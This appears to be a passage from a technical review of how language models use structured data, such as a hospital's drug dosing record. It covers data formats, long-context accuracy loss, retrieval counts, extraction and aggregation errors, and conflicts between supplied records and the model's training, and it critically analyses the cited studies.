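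YAML scored 75.4 percent, Markdown 74.9, and JSON and TOON 72.3 each. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.484). If format had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 48 percent of the time. A true difference of a few points is still possible.

Some models varied much more between formats. Llama 4 Maverick scored 71 percent with Markdown and 51 percent with JSON, while GPT-5.2 stayed between 83 and 85 percent in all four formats. McMillan ran each condition only once, so some difference between the best and worst formats is expected by chance. The smaller gaps therefore mean little, but a 20-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. Overall, the choice of model mattered more than the format, with the strongest group averaging 86.0 percent and the open-source group 64.6 percent.

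These results apply only loosely to Drug A. The models wrote queries instead of reading out values, and in the format comparison they searched files for the table descriptions, which were not in the prompt. The search also distorted the token counts. TOON files were about 25 percent smaller than YAML files, but models used 38 percent more tokens with them on average, partly because some models kept searching for patterns from more familiar formats.

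In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) tested TOON and TRON, another compact notation, in agents, which are systems where a model calls tools and acts on the results. They used four benchmarks and five configurations of open-weight models. When only the input was in the new notation, TRON saved up to 27 percent of tokens and TOON up to 18 percent, averaged across the benchmarks for each model. Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode saved the most tokens with TRON but also lost the most accuracy, 14 points. Mistral-Small-24B's score fell from 89 to 53 percent on part of one benchmark with TOON but rose 13 points on another.

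When the models also had to write their tool calls in the new notation, most of them failed almost completely at making several calls at once. Failed calls led to further attempts, and in some configurations these used up more tokens than the notation had saved. (The paper also cites changes of −7.7 and +2.7 percent from McMillan as effects of format. In the original they compare searching files with reading everything in the prompt.)

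A 27 percent saving on one drug record is a few dozen characters, which doesn't justify any loss of accuracy. JSON with clear field names is a reasonable default because training data contains so much of it, but developers should test the exact model they plan to use and repeat the test when they change the model.

In *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval*, Volpini, Raad and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding structured data to ordinary web pages improves a model's answers. They used JSON-LD, a form of JSON that labels the things on a page and links them to other entries, and asked 349 questions about travel, law, outdoor gear and blog articles. A second model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The average gain was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.18). The paper reports it as 0.17 points, although the averages in its results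 table, 3.62 and 3.89, differ by 0.27.

The small effect is little evidence about whether models can use JSON-LD, because much of the JSON-LD never reached the search index. The index used only about the first 20,000 characters of each document. Of the documents with JSON-LD, 88 percent were longer than that, and the added block typically began at character 18,510. If a hospital appends its dosing record to a long product leaflet, an index could leave out the record in the same way.

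Accuracy rose to 4.69 when the researchers rewrote the pages so that linked facts appeared as readable text. The plain pages had only linked to these facts, and the researchers had derived the reference answers from the same structured data, so the comparison favored the new format. For the outdoor gear shop, whose plain pages already stated the facts, accuracy barely changed (4.92 before and 4.91 after). The gain probably came more from making facts available than from their layout. If the record of Drug A links to an interaction warning, the software should fetch the warning and include its text. WordLift, which employs the researchers, sells linked-data tools.

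### More text in the prompt

Three studies suggest that skipping retrieval and putting the whole formulary in the prompt would reduce accuracy, even though it could fit in context windows that now hold hundreds of thousands of tokens. Their explanations for this conflict.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested both whether models can find information in a long input and whether they can use it. They inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short problems and measured how well models solved them. In a separate run, they asked the two open models they tested to recite the facts and the question word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 percent.

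The inserted text came from essays, which might have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced it with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler, so that the model could not attend to it but the facts stayed just as far from the question. On a task that required adding three numbers from a list of 50, which is similar to adding up a day's doses, Llama's accuracy fell from 97 to 47 percent with 30,000 masked tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors on this task with the same amount of blank space, although they lost a few points on some other tasks. The results for a Claude model are hard to use because the paper prints identical figures for two tasks.

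Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tests 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. Chroma, which sells a database for similarity search, hid one sentence in a long text and asked a question about it. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question's wording differed more from the hidden sentence's. Adding a similar but wrong sentence, such as a professor's best writing tip when the answer was a classmate's, reduced accuracy further, and adding four reduced it more. Claude models tended to decline to answer when unsure, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

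Liu (2026) argues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that competing statements cause most of the loss in accuracy. The test surrounded sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" with either neutral text or competing sentences of the same form. Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 96 percent accuracy or better with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, but fell to between 11 and 21 percent with competing sentences in the same positions.

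The explanation starts from the share of attention that a head gives to the relevant text:

```
a* = exp(s*) / [exp(s*) + Σ exp(s_j)]
```

Here *s\** is the attention score of the relevant text, treated as a single item, and the sum runs over the scores *s_j* of everything else. In an invented example, the relevant text scores 10 and each neutral token scores 0. With a thousand neutral tokens, the relevant text still gets 96 percent of the attention. One rival that also scores 10 would cut its share to 50 percent, as would about 22,000 neutral tokens. Across 126,473 trials, a measure based on *a\** explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much probability the correct answer lost, depending on the model, while length explained 2 to 8 percent. These results are correlational because Liu did not manipulate attention directly.

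The most harmful sentences gave the same key a different value, such as a second code for the river. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was at least 97 percent without such a conflict and between 25 and 52 percent with at least one. Nothing in the text marked which code was right, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. Guessing evenly between two codes would halve the right code's probability, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B a single conflict reduced it to about a quarter of its original value, on a geometric average. The model's own error is therefore only the part of the loss that the ambiguity doesn't explain.

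Sentences about other keys, which resemble the records of other drugs, did little harm in these short contexts, but the keys were ordinary nouns that are easy to tell apart, unlike Drug A and Drug A XR. Liu also could not measure the effect of these sentences in longer contexts, because every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one conflict.

### Whether the studies conflict

The findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Liu tested whether models could find a value, while Du and colleagues tested whether they could use one to solve a problem. Both found that models could locate or recite facts in long inputs. Liu's question also repeated the relevant sentence almost word for word, which makes copying easy. The wording often differed in Chroma's tests, which may explain why accuracy fell there even without misleading sentences.

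The main dispute is whether masking is a fair test of length. Liu repeated the masking experiment on multiple-choice questions with two models and found similar losses. In the code-finding task, though, masking 32,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it at all. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers that does not occur in training, so it is a poor test of length. This weakens the strongest evidence that length alone has an effect. However, Liu also found losses with blank space on multiple-choice questions, and did not test visible neutral text on those questions beyond 4,096 tokens. It is still unknown whether longer stretches of ordinary irrelevant text harm reasoning by themselves. Liu's main tests also used models with at most 3 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that a hospital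 would probably use.

The record's position seems to matter less than the text around it. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did worst with facts in the middle of a long input, but Chroma tried 11 positions and found no notable difference. When Du and colleagues moved the facts next to the question, performance still fell by up to 20 percent with 30,000 blank tokens in the prompt. Placing the record just before the nurse's question does no harm, but it doesn't make a long prompt safe.

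### How many records to include

When the software knows the drug's identifier, one record is enough for a question about one drug. Any further record can only add competing numbers. Similarity search is different, because the right record may not come first. The chance of a correct answer with *k* records is then roughly a product:

```
P(correct) = P(right record is among the k) × P(model uses it correctly, given k records)
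```

The first factor rises with *k* and the second usually falls. With invented figures:

| Records | Right record included | Model uses it correctly | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.990 | 0.941 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.960 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.920 | 0.915 |

Five records are best here, but the best number depends on the search, the model and how similar the records are, so developers have to measure these factors on their own data. Even with the best number of records, the result is below the 0.990 that an exact key would give with a single record. Improving identification is therefore usually better than adding records.

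Conflicting limits for the same drug correspond to the rival codes in Liu's test, so the software should resolve them before the model runs, for instance by taking the newer of two entries from the same source. If no rule applies, it should show both entries to a pharmacist. Abdullah and Mamun faced a similar problem with 93 brand names that covered different ingredients in different dosage forms. They kept all the ingredients for each name, reasoning that an unnecessary warning does less harm than a missed one. That works for warnings but not for dose limits, because the nurse needs a single maximum.

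Old records also accumulate during a long session. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models searching the web over many steps often gave up or settled for an uncertain wrong answer well before the context window was full. Prompting them to continue made almost no difference. Deleting all but the latest tool results raised GLM-4.7's average accuracy over three benchmarks from 51.8 to 59.9 percent, although the model also made more tool calls. When the nurse moves on to another drug, the hospital software should remove Drug A's record or start a new conversation.

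An application that needs a long document can split the work into two steps. Du and colleagues had the model first copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem from a new, short prompt with only those facts. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on another benchmark. In a dosing application, code can often do the first step more reliably than a model by selecting fields from the database.

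Some questions need several records. A patient who takes 12 drugs has 66 possible pairs to check for interactions, and a prompt with all 12 records gives the model many chances to mix up their values. The software can instead look up each pair in an interaction table, as the prescription app does, and pass only the interactions it finds to the model for explanation.

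## Errors in using data that are present and correct

Even when the prompt contains a correct and complete record of Drug A, the model's reply can be wrong. How often this happens depends largely on what the question requires the model to do with the record. The table lists six tasks, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Task | Example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a value | What is the maximum single dose of Drug A? | A shifted decimal point: 2 mg |
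| Select a record | The same question, with several drugs in the prompt | The limit for Drug A XR: 60 mg |
| Filter | Which of these drugs need at least six hours between doses? | A list with one drug missing |
| Aggregate | How much Drug A has the patient had today? | A wrong total |
| Combine fields | What schedule do the limits allow? | 20 mg every six hours |
| Explain | Why is 20 mg every six hours too much? | Correct figures with a wrong reason |

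### Copying a value

Recent models copy values from a short, clean source almost without error. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026), two models extracted 224 facts from a curated excerpt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got all of them right, and about 1 percent of the values that Qwen-plus returned were wrong. Hand-written rules also got everything right. When the rules do fail, they return nothing, whereas the models' errors were plausible values.

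A model can score perfectly on 224 facts and still have an error rate that would matter in a hospital. If errors are independent, a model that gets 1.3 percent of values wrong would pass such a test about one time in 20.

Units are a particular risk, because a model may convert a value when it should copy it. *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026) describes a model that wrote widths of 3.8 and 13.0 as 0.38 and 1.3, probably because it confused nanometers and ångströms, which differ by a factor of ten. The JSON schema given to the model did not prevent the error, because the wrong values were still numbers in the right field. The same tenfold error would turn 20 mg of Drug A into 2 mg or 200 mg.

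### Finding, filtering and adding up

The data that software fetches are often much longer than the record of Drug A. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) collected real JSON responses from six web services, including ones for hotel bookings, flight seats and company filings. The average response length ranged from 24,000 to 74,000 characters across the services. The researchers wrote 1,298 questions, of which 580 required a single value, 394 required all entries that met a condition, and 324 required a result calculated from several entries.

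The researchers tested 15 models, the newest from 2025, in two ways. In one, the model read the JSON and wrote the answer. In the other, the model wrote a Python program to extract the answer, and the researchers ran it. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for three of the models when the prompt also contained a schema.

| Model and method | Single value | Filtering | Aggregation | All questions |
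|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, reading | 95.7 | 44.7 | 56.5 | 70.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, code | 78.8 | 64.2 | 78.4 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o, reading | 90.5 | 41.9 | 45.1 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4o, code | 79.7 | 60.7 | 84.6 | 75.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, reading | 31.6 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 28.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, code | 86.4 | 67.5 | 96.6 | 83.2 |

The paper's introduction gives 77 percent as the highest accuracy for GPT-4o, but the best result in its detailed table is 83.2 percent, for gpt-oss-120b with code. No model that read the data directly got more than 70.4 percent of all questions right.

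Models that read the data did well on questions about single values but badly on everything else. Most of them scored lower on filtering than on aggregation, although filtering seems simpler. The scoring may explain this, since a filtered list counts as correct only if every entry is right, while the answer to an aggregation question is often one number.

The model gpt-oss-120b can probably filter despite its score of zero. The researchers limited replies to 1,000 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it reaches an answer, and exact-match scoring counts a correct answer as wrong if it has any extra words around it. Formatting does not explain all the errors, because every model scored well below 90 percent even under the most lenient of three scoring methods.

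Code helps most when the answer requires comparison or arithmetic. When GPT-4o wrote code instead of reading the data directly, 40 percent of the aggregation questions went from wrong to right and 2 percent from right to wrong. Code made results worse on questions about single values, where 14 percent went from right to wrong and only 1 percent from wrong to right. A program can compare prices exactly, but the model has to write it for the format in which the prices are stored. In some responses, for example, the price was text that began with "USD". Asking the models to reason step by step had similar effects. It generally helped with filtering and aggregation, but 14 of the 15 models did better on single values without it.

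Adding a schema to the prompt raised accuracy by up to about 12 points for models that wrote code. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, rose from 62.4 to 74.3 percent. Fewer than half of the models gained from the schema when they read the data directly, and Granite 3.3 8B lost almost 14 points. A schema therefore seems more useful for writing a program than for reading values directly, perhaps because in direct reading it lengthens a prompt that is already long.

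### Right field, wrong record

Kate and colleagues also examined 50 failures by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. One common mistake was to take the right field from the wrong record. For example, a model gave the area of one type of hotel room when asked for the area of another. The number was real and came from a field with the correct name, so the reply would not look wrong to someone without the data.

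Similar field names caused other errors. One hotel service returned a `name`, a `room_name` and a `name_without_policy` for each room, with different values, and models picked the wrong one. Nested data also caused errors. In one example, a journey from Munich to Stockholm consisted of two flights with a stop in Helsinki. When asked where the first flight arrived, the model gave the airport code for Stockholm, where the whole journey ended.

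A drug record with nested limits could produce the same error. If Drug A's renal field held a separate maximum daily dose for patients with kidney disease, the record would contain two daily limits. A model could then give the general limit to a nurse who had asked about such a patient.

To test whether complicated data caused the errors, the researchers cut each response down to the parts the answer required. This made the responses about 12 times shorter on average and raised accuracy by 8 to 38 points in the subset of models they tested. The result is an upper bound, because they used the code behind the reference answers to decide what to keep. The test also doesn't separate the effect of simpler structure from the effect of shorter text. Still, it supports using code to select fields before passing the data to the model, at least when the developer knows which fields a question needs.

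The overall scores depend on the mix of questions. All 1,298 questions came from 50 templates, and one hotel service supplied 352 of the 580 single-value questions. The same models would score quite differently in an application that mostly needed totals.

### Results with newer models

Newer models are more accurate, but their accuracy still falls as the task becomes more complex. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) put whole spreadsheets of invented investment data into the prompt as comma-separated text and tested ten model configurations, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, both released in February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, answering 82.4 percent of questions correctly.

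The three best models answered 94 percent of simple lookups correctly, 84 percent of filtering questions and 76 percent of aggregations. They got only 33 percent right on complex aggregation, a category with a single question template, which asked for the median of a ratio across all funds. Accuracy also depended on file size. Averaged over all ten configurations, it was 86.2 percent on the easiest file and 48.6 percent on the largest, which listed 152 companies.

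*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) gave nine models access to the business systems of an invented company through tools. The models averaged 92.6 percent on simple filtering and 3.7 percent on questions that required several linked lookups. The low score could reflect one unusually hard question, since the benchmark has only 33 questions. Nine models attempting a single question three times each would give 27 answers, and one correct answer in 27 is 3.7 percent.

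Agents that query a database can do much better than models that read rows of text. For *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers generated data for simulated companies, along with programs that compute the correct answers. State-of-the-art agents gave the same answers as these programs in up to 94 percent of runs, ignoring differences in format. This figure is not comparable with the 83.2 percent above, because the questions and the way the agents accessed the data differed. All the models tested still made errors on the harder questions, which combined several business events.

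Many of the difficulties in these simulated companies concerned the meaning of correct data. A sales table might use code 4 for a canceled order, with the definition in a separate document. A memo might exclude staff discounts from revenue. The models did poorly with only the database schema, and a single relevant document raised their accuracy by 9 to 17 points. The record of Drug A has a similar gap, because `max_daily_dose_mg` could refer to a calendar day or to any 24-hour period. A patient who took 60 mg late in the evening might be allowed another dose after midnight under the first reading but not the second.

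### Combining fields

A schedule for Drug A has to satisfy three limits at once. For a dose of *d* mg every *h* hours, where *h* divides evenly into 24, they are:

```
d ≤ 20               maximum single dose, in mg
h ≥ 6                minimum interval, in hours
d × (24 / h) ≤ 60    maximum daily dose, in mg
```

In the earlier example, "20 mg every six hours" copies the first two limits correctly but breaks the third, since four doses a day add up to 80 mg.

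The record contains neither the 4 nor the 80, so the attention heads that copy tokens from the prompt can't supply them. The model has to work out the number of doses, multiply, and then compare the result with a field that the question may not mention. A program that only checks whether the numbers in the reply appear in the record will find both and miss the error, which lies in a relation between fields.

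Models often state plausible relations that the data do not support. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, had four open-weight models write up to 20 statements about each of 100 invented tables. Each table had only 15 rows, and the statements used words such as "all", "most" and "no". For example, a model might write that most people over 70 are retired or self-employed, which a reader can check only by counting rows.

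Between 96 and 100 percent of the statements referred only to things in the table, but the share that were true ranged from 48.7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 93.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b. Instructing Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, to use only the supplied data would not have helped much, because it already almost never brought in outside information.

### Explanations and missing facts

To explain something, a model must choose facts as well as relate them. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) tested this with timing data from Formula 1 races. Each prompt supplied data on pit stops, tires and gaps between cars, and asked the model to explain a decision about race strategy. In one reply, GPT-5.4 mini correctly reported that one driver had stopped on lap 12 and his rival on lap 13. It then reversed the comparison, much as in the 80 mg schedule, by saying that the driver who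 stopped on lap 12 had stayed out a lap longer.

The data also make it possible to measure omissions, because a program can list the relevant facts for each decision. Santillana uses two measures:

```
precision = supported claims in the reply / all claims in the reply
recall    = relevant facts correctly stated / all relevant facts
```

Suppose a nurse asks for the dosing limits of Drug A and the relevant facts are its three limits. The reply "The maximum single dose is 20 mg" makes one claim, which is correct, so its precision is 1. Its recall is 1/3 because it omits the daily maximum and the interval between doses. A second reply gives all three limits and adds that the nurse should give the drug with food, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/4. The first reply ranks higher on precision alone, although a nurse who relied on it could give 20 mg every hour.

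A model can therefore raise its precision by saying less. *F1*, a common way to combine the two measures, makes this less rewarding:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The first reply scores 0.50 and the second 0.86. But even F1 treats all facts as equally important, so it can't show whether a missing fact is a minor detail or a dose limit.

In English, three of the models that Santillana tested had similar precision and very different recall:

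| Model | Precision | Recall | Claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 8.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 8.9 |

Precision alone would barely distinguish these models, but GPT-5.5 left out or misstated almost half of the relevant facts. Grok was scored on fewer questions because the hosting platform's content filter blocked 71 of its 207 English inputs. It also did much worse in Portuguese, where its recall of 0.46 gave it the lowest F1 of the six models despite the highest precision, 0.89.

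Recall can be low even when there is little data. The same paper repeats the test with weather records, which are about as short as the record of Drug A and contain only a few facts, such as temperature, wind and the chance of rain. In English, GPT-5.5 had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.51 on these records.

The first prompt asked for an explanation rather than a complete list, so Santillana tested whether this caused the omissions. A second prompt told five of the models, excluding Claude, to state every fact the data supported. Mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini improved, but Grok dropped from 0.84 to 0.27.

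The paper doesn't fully explain this strange result. It suggests that the models wrote more without adding the facts that mattered, which lowered their precision, but its own table shows that precision stayed the same or rose. The result may come from a measurement fault. A language model extracts the claims from each reply for scoring, and the paper warns that failed extractions can count as zero without any error message. Such failures reversed one of its rankings until a corrected run. It is too early to conclude that asking for completeness usually backfires, but a developer can't assume that the instruction works either, and should count the required facts in the replies.

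The study has other limits. It has a single author, and no human judges checked the scores. The scores correlated moderately (0.55) with another language model's ratings on a sample of 120 explanations. The extractor also recognizes only certain kinds of claim. In one case, a model's reply mentioned a driver and an effect on the championship, neither of which was in the data, but still got a perfect score for precision. In a drug application, a checker that recognized only doses and intervals would likewise miss invented advice about food.

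### Why error rates from different studies don't compare

Published error rates for output of the same quality can differ several times over, depending on whether they count whole texts or individual claims. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) found at least one error in more than 80 percent of the texts that Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr generated from structured data. If each text made ten claims and errors were independent, an error rate of 15 percent per claim would be enough to produce that figure. The models are long out of date, so the figure is of historical interest only.

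A per-claim rate can also be converted to a per-reply rate. In the Formula 1 test, GPT-5.5 had a precision of 0.86 and averaged 5.9 claims per reply. If unsupported claims occurred independently, only about 41 percent of its replies would contain none, and a vendor could truthfully quote either the precision or this percentage.

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* repeats the 2024 test with newer models but reports a third quantity, the average number of errors per text. For GPT-4.1, this ranged from 0.12 for short descriptions of entities to 1.05 for phone specifications. This average does not show how many texts contain an error, because a few texts may contain most of the errors. The judges were also told not to count omissions, so a model could do well in this test and still have low recall.

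| Study | What it counts | How it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kate and colleagues | Correct answers | A program requires an exact match |
| Ravnik and colleagues | Correct answers | A program accepts close matches, and models judge about half of the answers |
| Eida and colleagues | True statements | Each tested model writes code to check its own statements |
| Santillana | Supported claims and stated facts | A model extracts claims and a program compares them with the data |
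| *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* | Errors per text | Two models mark errors, and humans check a sample |
| Kasner and Dušek | Texts with at least one error | Human annotators and GPT-4 mark errors |

The choice of judge can change the result considerably. In a sample of 48 weather reports from the repeated test, GPT-5.1 marked 204 errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 286. They differed most in how they classified errors. GPT-5.1 labeled 20 passages uncheckable and 7 misleading, while Gemini labeled 1 uncheckable and 57 misleading. The human annotators, three of the researchers, also disagreed about what was misleading. The two models still ranked the tested systems in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.955 between their average error counts. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than the error rates themselves.

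Code that checks a model's statements can also be wrong. Eida and colleagues checked statements about a sample of tables by hand and judged 80.1 percent of them true, while the code marked 74.6 percent as true. In 172 of the 211 disagreements, the code rejected a statement that a human accepted. Some programs treated "most" as "all". The gap was widest for the smallest model, which wrote the worst statements and the worst code to check them.

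The definition of a correct number varies. Ravnik and colleagues accept a number within 5 percent of the reference value, which is reasonable for rounded financial figures. Under that rule, 20.9 mg would count as a correct answer to a question about Drug A's 20 mg limit. To get an error rate for dosing schedules, a developer has to first define what counts as an error, then measure errors on schedules rather than on single values.

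## Data that contradict the model's training or are themselves wrong

When the record conflicts with what the model learned in training, the model can err by replacing a correct value in the record with one from memory, or by repeating a wrong value from the record even though it learned the right one.

Suppose one hospital's record correctly lists the maximum daily dose of Drug A as 60 mg, but the model, trained on an old leaflet, tends to give 40 mg. A second hospital has the outdated record described earlier, which lists 60 mg when the correct maximum is now 40 mg.

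| | Reply of 60 mg, from the record | Reply of 40 mg, from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Record right, memory wrong | Correct | Overrides a correct record |
| Record stale, memory right | Repeats a wrong record | Correct |

The model receives the same prompt at both hospitals, so it has no basis for determining which row applies. An instruction to follow the record over its training helps the first hospital and harms the second, and the opposite instruction does the reverse. Distinguishing the two cases requires more information, such as the date the manufacturer changed the limit.

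### Which failure is worse

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both failures with 1,294 questions, 249 of them about drug doses. They gave each model a document containing the answer, changed that answer by varying amounts, and compared the model's replies with its answers without the document. The six models are now old, but few tests cover both rows of the table.

GPT-4o answered from memory in 4.1 percent of cases where only the document was right, and copied the document's error in 60.8 percent of cases where only its memory was right. Claude Opus ignored correct documents at almost the same rate (4.2 percent) but copied wrong ones only 31.3 percent of the time, so a model can make fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other.

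For a given model, though, reducing one failure tends to increase the other. The researchers tried a correction that used the answer from memory whenever the model had been relatively more confident in it. In GPT-4o this cut copied errors from 60.8 to about 21 percent, but raised overrides from 4 to 17 percent. (The paper gives the changes as 30.4 to 10.7 percent and 2.1 to 8.5 percent. These figures are half as large, apparently because they are shares of a test split evenly between the two situations.)

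Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on *r*, the share of disagreements in which the record is right:

```
error rate = r × override rate + (1 − r) × copying rate
```

The table applies this formula to GPT-4o's figures. It leaves out replies that matched neither source.

| Record right in | Errors without correction | Errors with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of disagreements | 32% | 19% |
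| 75% | 18% | 18% |
| 95% | 7% | 17% |
| 99% | 5% | 17% |

A well-kept formulary would be near the bottom of this table. Without a document, GPT-4o answered only 57.8 percent of the dose questions correctly. If the formulary were right on 99 percent of doses and its errors were independent of the model's, it would also be right in about 99 percent of the disagreements where one side is right. Overriding the formulary would then clearly cause more errors than following it. The advantage of following it is less clear with a better-informed model. If the model were also right on 99 percent of doses without the formulary, the formulary would be right in only half of those disagreements.

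Copying is worse when the record is outdated, but only if the model's training data include the new value. If the manufacturer lowered the limit last month, the record and the model's memory probably both give 60 mg, so the model would have no disagreement to notice. These error rates also don't measure the harm each error could cause. Repeating the outdated limit could lead to an overdose, while wrongly answering 40 mg could leave a patient undertreated.

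### A test that found little conflict

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* tests whether models override structured data. Its dataset contains 2,847 sets of one to nine triples, built from questions about Czech and Slovak local knowledge. Of these sets, 1,023 were factual. Another 912 were counterfactual, with real people, places or dates swapped for others of the same type, and 912 were fictional, with invented names.

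Nine open-weight models, with 1.7 to 122 billion parameters, turned each set into a sentence or two in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Another model, Kimi K3, scored all 102,492 texts for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores for factual sets that had both a fictional and a counterfactual version.

| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
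|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |

Across all models, counterfactual data lowered the score by 0.049 points, but model size had a much larger effect. Kimi marked hallucinations in 0.6 to 0.7 percent of the large models' texts, regardless of whether the model had classified the data as true, false or fictional. For small models, the range was 3.6 to 12.8 percent.

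An average difference as small as 0.049 can hide rare serious errors. Under the scoring rules, a text with one wrong value gets a 4, so the difference could mean one extra error in about every 20 texts, which would be far too many for dosing schedules.

The penalty could also be an artifact of the scoring. On a sample that the researchers scored by hand, Kimi scored factual texts 0.35 points higher than they did and counterfactual texts 0.16 points higher. The difference of 0.19 points is about four times the penalty, so this bias toward factual texts could explain all of it.

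The same texts seemed to show a much stronger conflict when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged them. It put the penalty at 0.177, more than three times as high, and marked hallucinations in 3.2 to 10.7 percent of the large models' texts. Its agreement with the human scores was lower than Kimi's, at 0.35 compared with 0.71 on texts not used to tune the judge's prompt (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The researchers then told the models to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it seemed false. The average score fell by only 0.012, and nearly half of the texts were word for word the same. The original prompt was already strict, so the new instruction added little. Larger changes in opposite directions also partly cancelled out in the average, as Llama 4 Scout lost 0.19 points and Gemma 4 E2B gained 0.12. The paper attributes the largest changes to formatting in Upper Sorbian.

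In one clear override, Llama 4 Scout was given a counterfactual triple that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and wrote 1620, the historical date. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because he had not yet been born. That reply at least shows the reader that something is wrong. A silent replacement like the first is more dangerous in dosing software, because a nurse who saw 40 mg instead of 60 mg would not be able to tell that the model had changed the value.

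The results may understate how often models override drug records. The best model classified only 54 percent of the sets correctly as factual, counterfactual or fictional, when guessing would give about 33 percent. This suggests that the models had learned little about these facts in training, and so had little basis for overriding the data in the prompt. The doses of common drugs, however, probably appear many times in training data.

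### Why other studies find more conflict

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that the effect of contradicting a model's training depends on what the model has to do with the data. They identified facts that each model stated consistently, wrote passages that contradicted those facts, and used the same passages in several tasks. When the model only had to extract a sentence, the contradiction made almost no difference. When it had to answer multiple-choice questions from the passage alone, GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points of accuracy on passages with implausible claims, such as the claim that a dance party had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos.

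Turning triples into a sentence is close to extraction, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Answering a nurse who asks for the maximum dose is also close to extraction. Judging whether a schedule is safe requires more interpretation, so what the model learned in training can influence the answer more.

Whether a model follows false data also depends on the order of the conversation. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film, after showing them a sentence that gave a wrong answer. In a second version, the models answered each question from memory before they saw the false sentence. The table gives the percentage of replies that followed the false sentence.

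| Model | False sentence from the start | After an answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 |

After answering from memory, most models were also less likely to follow the false sentence when the fact was well known. Claude followed it in 95.3 percent of cases for the most obscure subjects and 71.7 percent for the most popular. Hospital software should therefore fetch the record before the model first answers a question about a drug, because an earlier answer stays in the context window and can make the model less likely to follow the record.

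The wording of the instruction had the largest effect. On a subset of 100 questions, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time when told to use only the document, but in 6 to 71 percent of cases when told to use their own knowledge. This is compatible with the small effect of the "authoritative" instruction, because those models were already limited to the data by their prompt.

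The study has one author. Without help, the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so in many cases they had no correct answer from training for the false sentence to contradict.

The choice of test set can change the result even when the model and the measure stay the same. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026), Qwen3-8B assigned a higher probability to the answer in the passage than to its own in 88 percent of examples from NQ-Swap and 98 percent from ConflictQA, so it favored its own answer six times as often on NQ-Swap. Differences in how well models have learned the facts may also explain why Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models favored memory more. Their test used capital cities, which appear in training data far more often than Czech local history.

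Finally, a language model used as a judge can face the same conflict between data and training as the model it scores. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommended treating toothache at home with motor oil. Asked whether home treatment was possible, a model faithfully repeated this advice. The reference answer was "yes", but GPT-4o marked the reply as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Counting faithful replies to false data as errors makes models appear to override the data more often than they do. For doses, a program that compares numbers avoids this problem.

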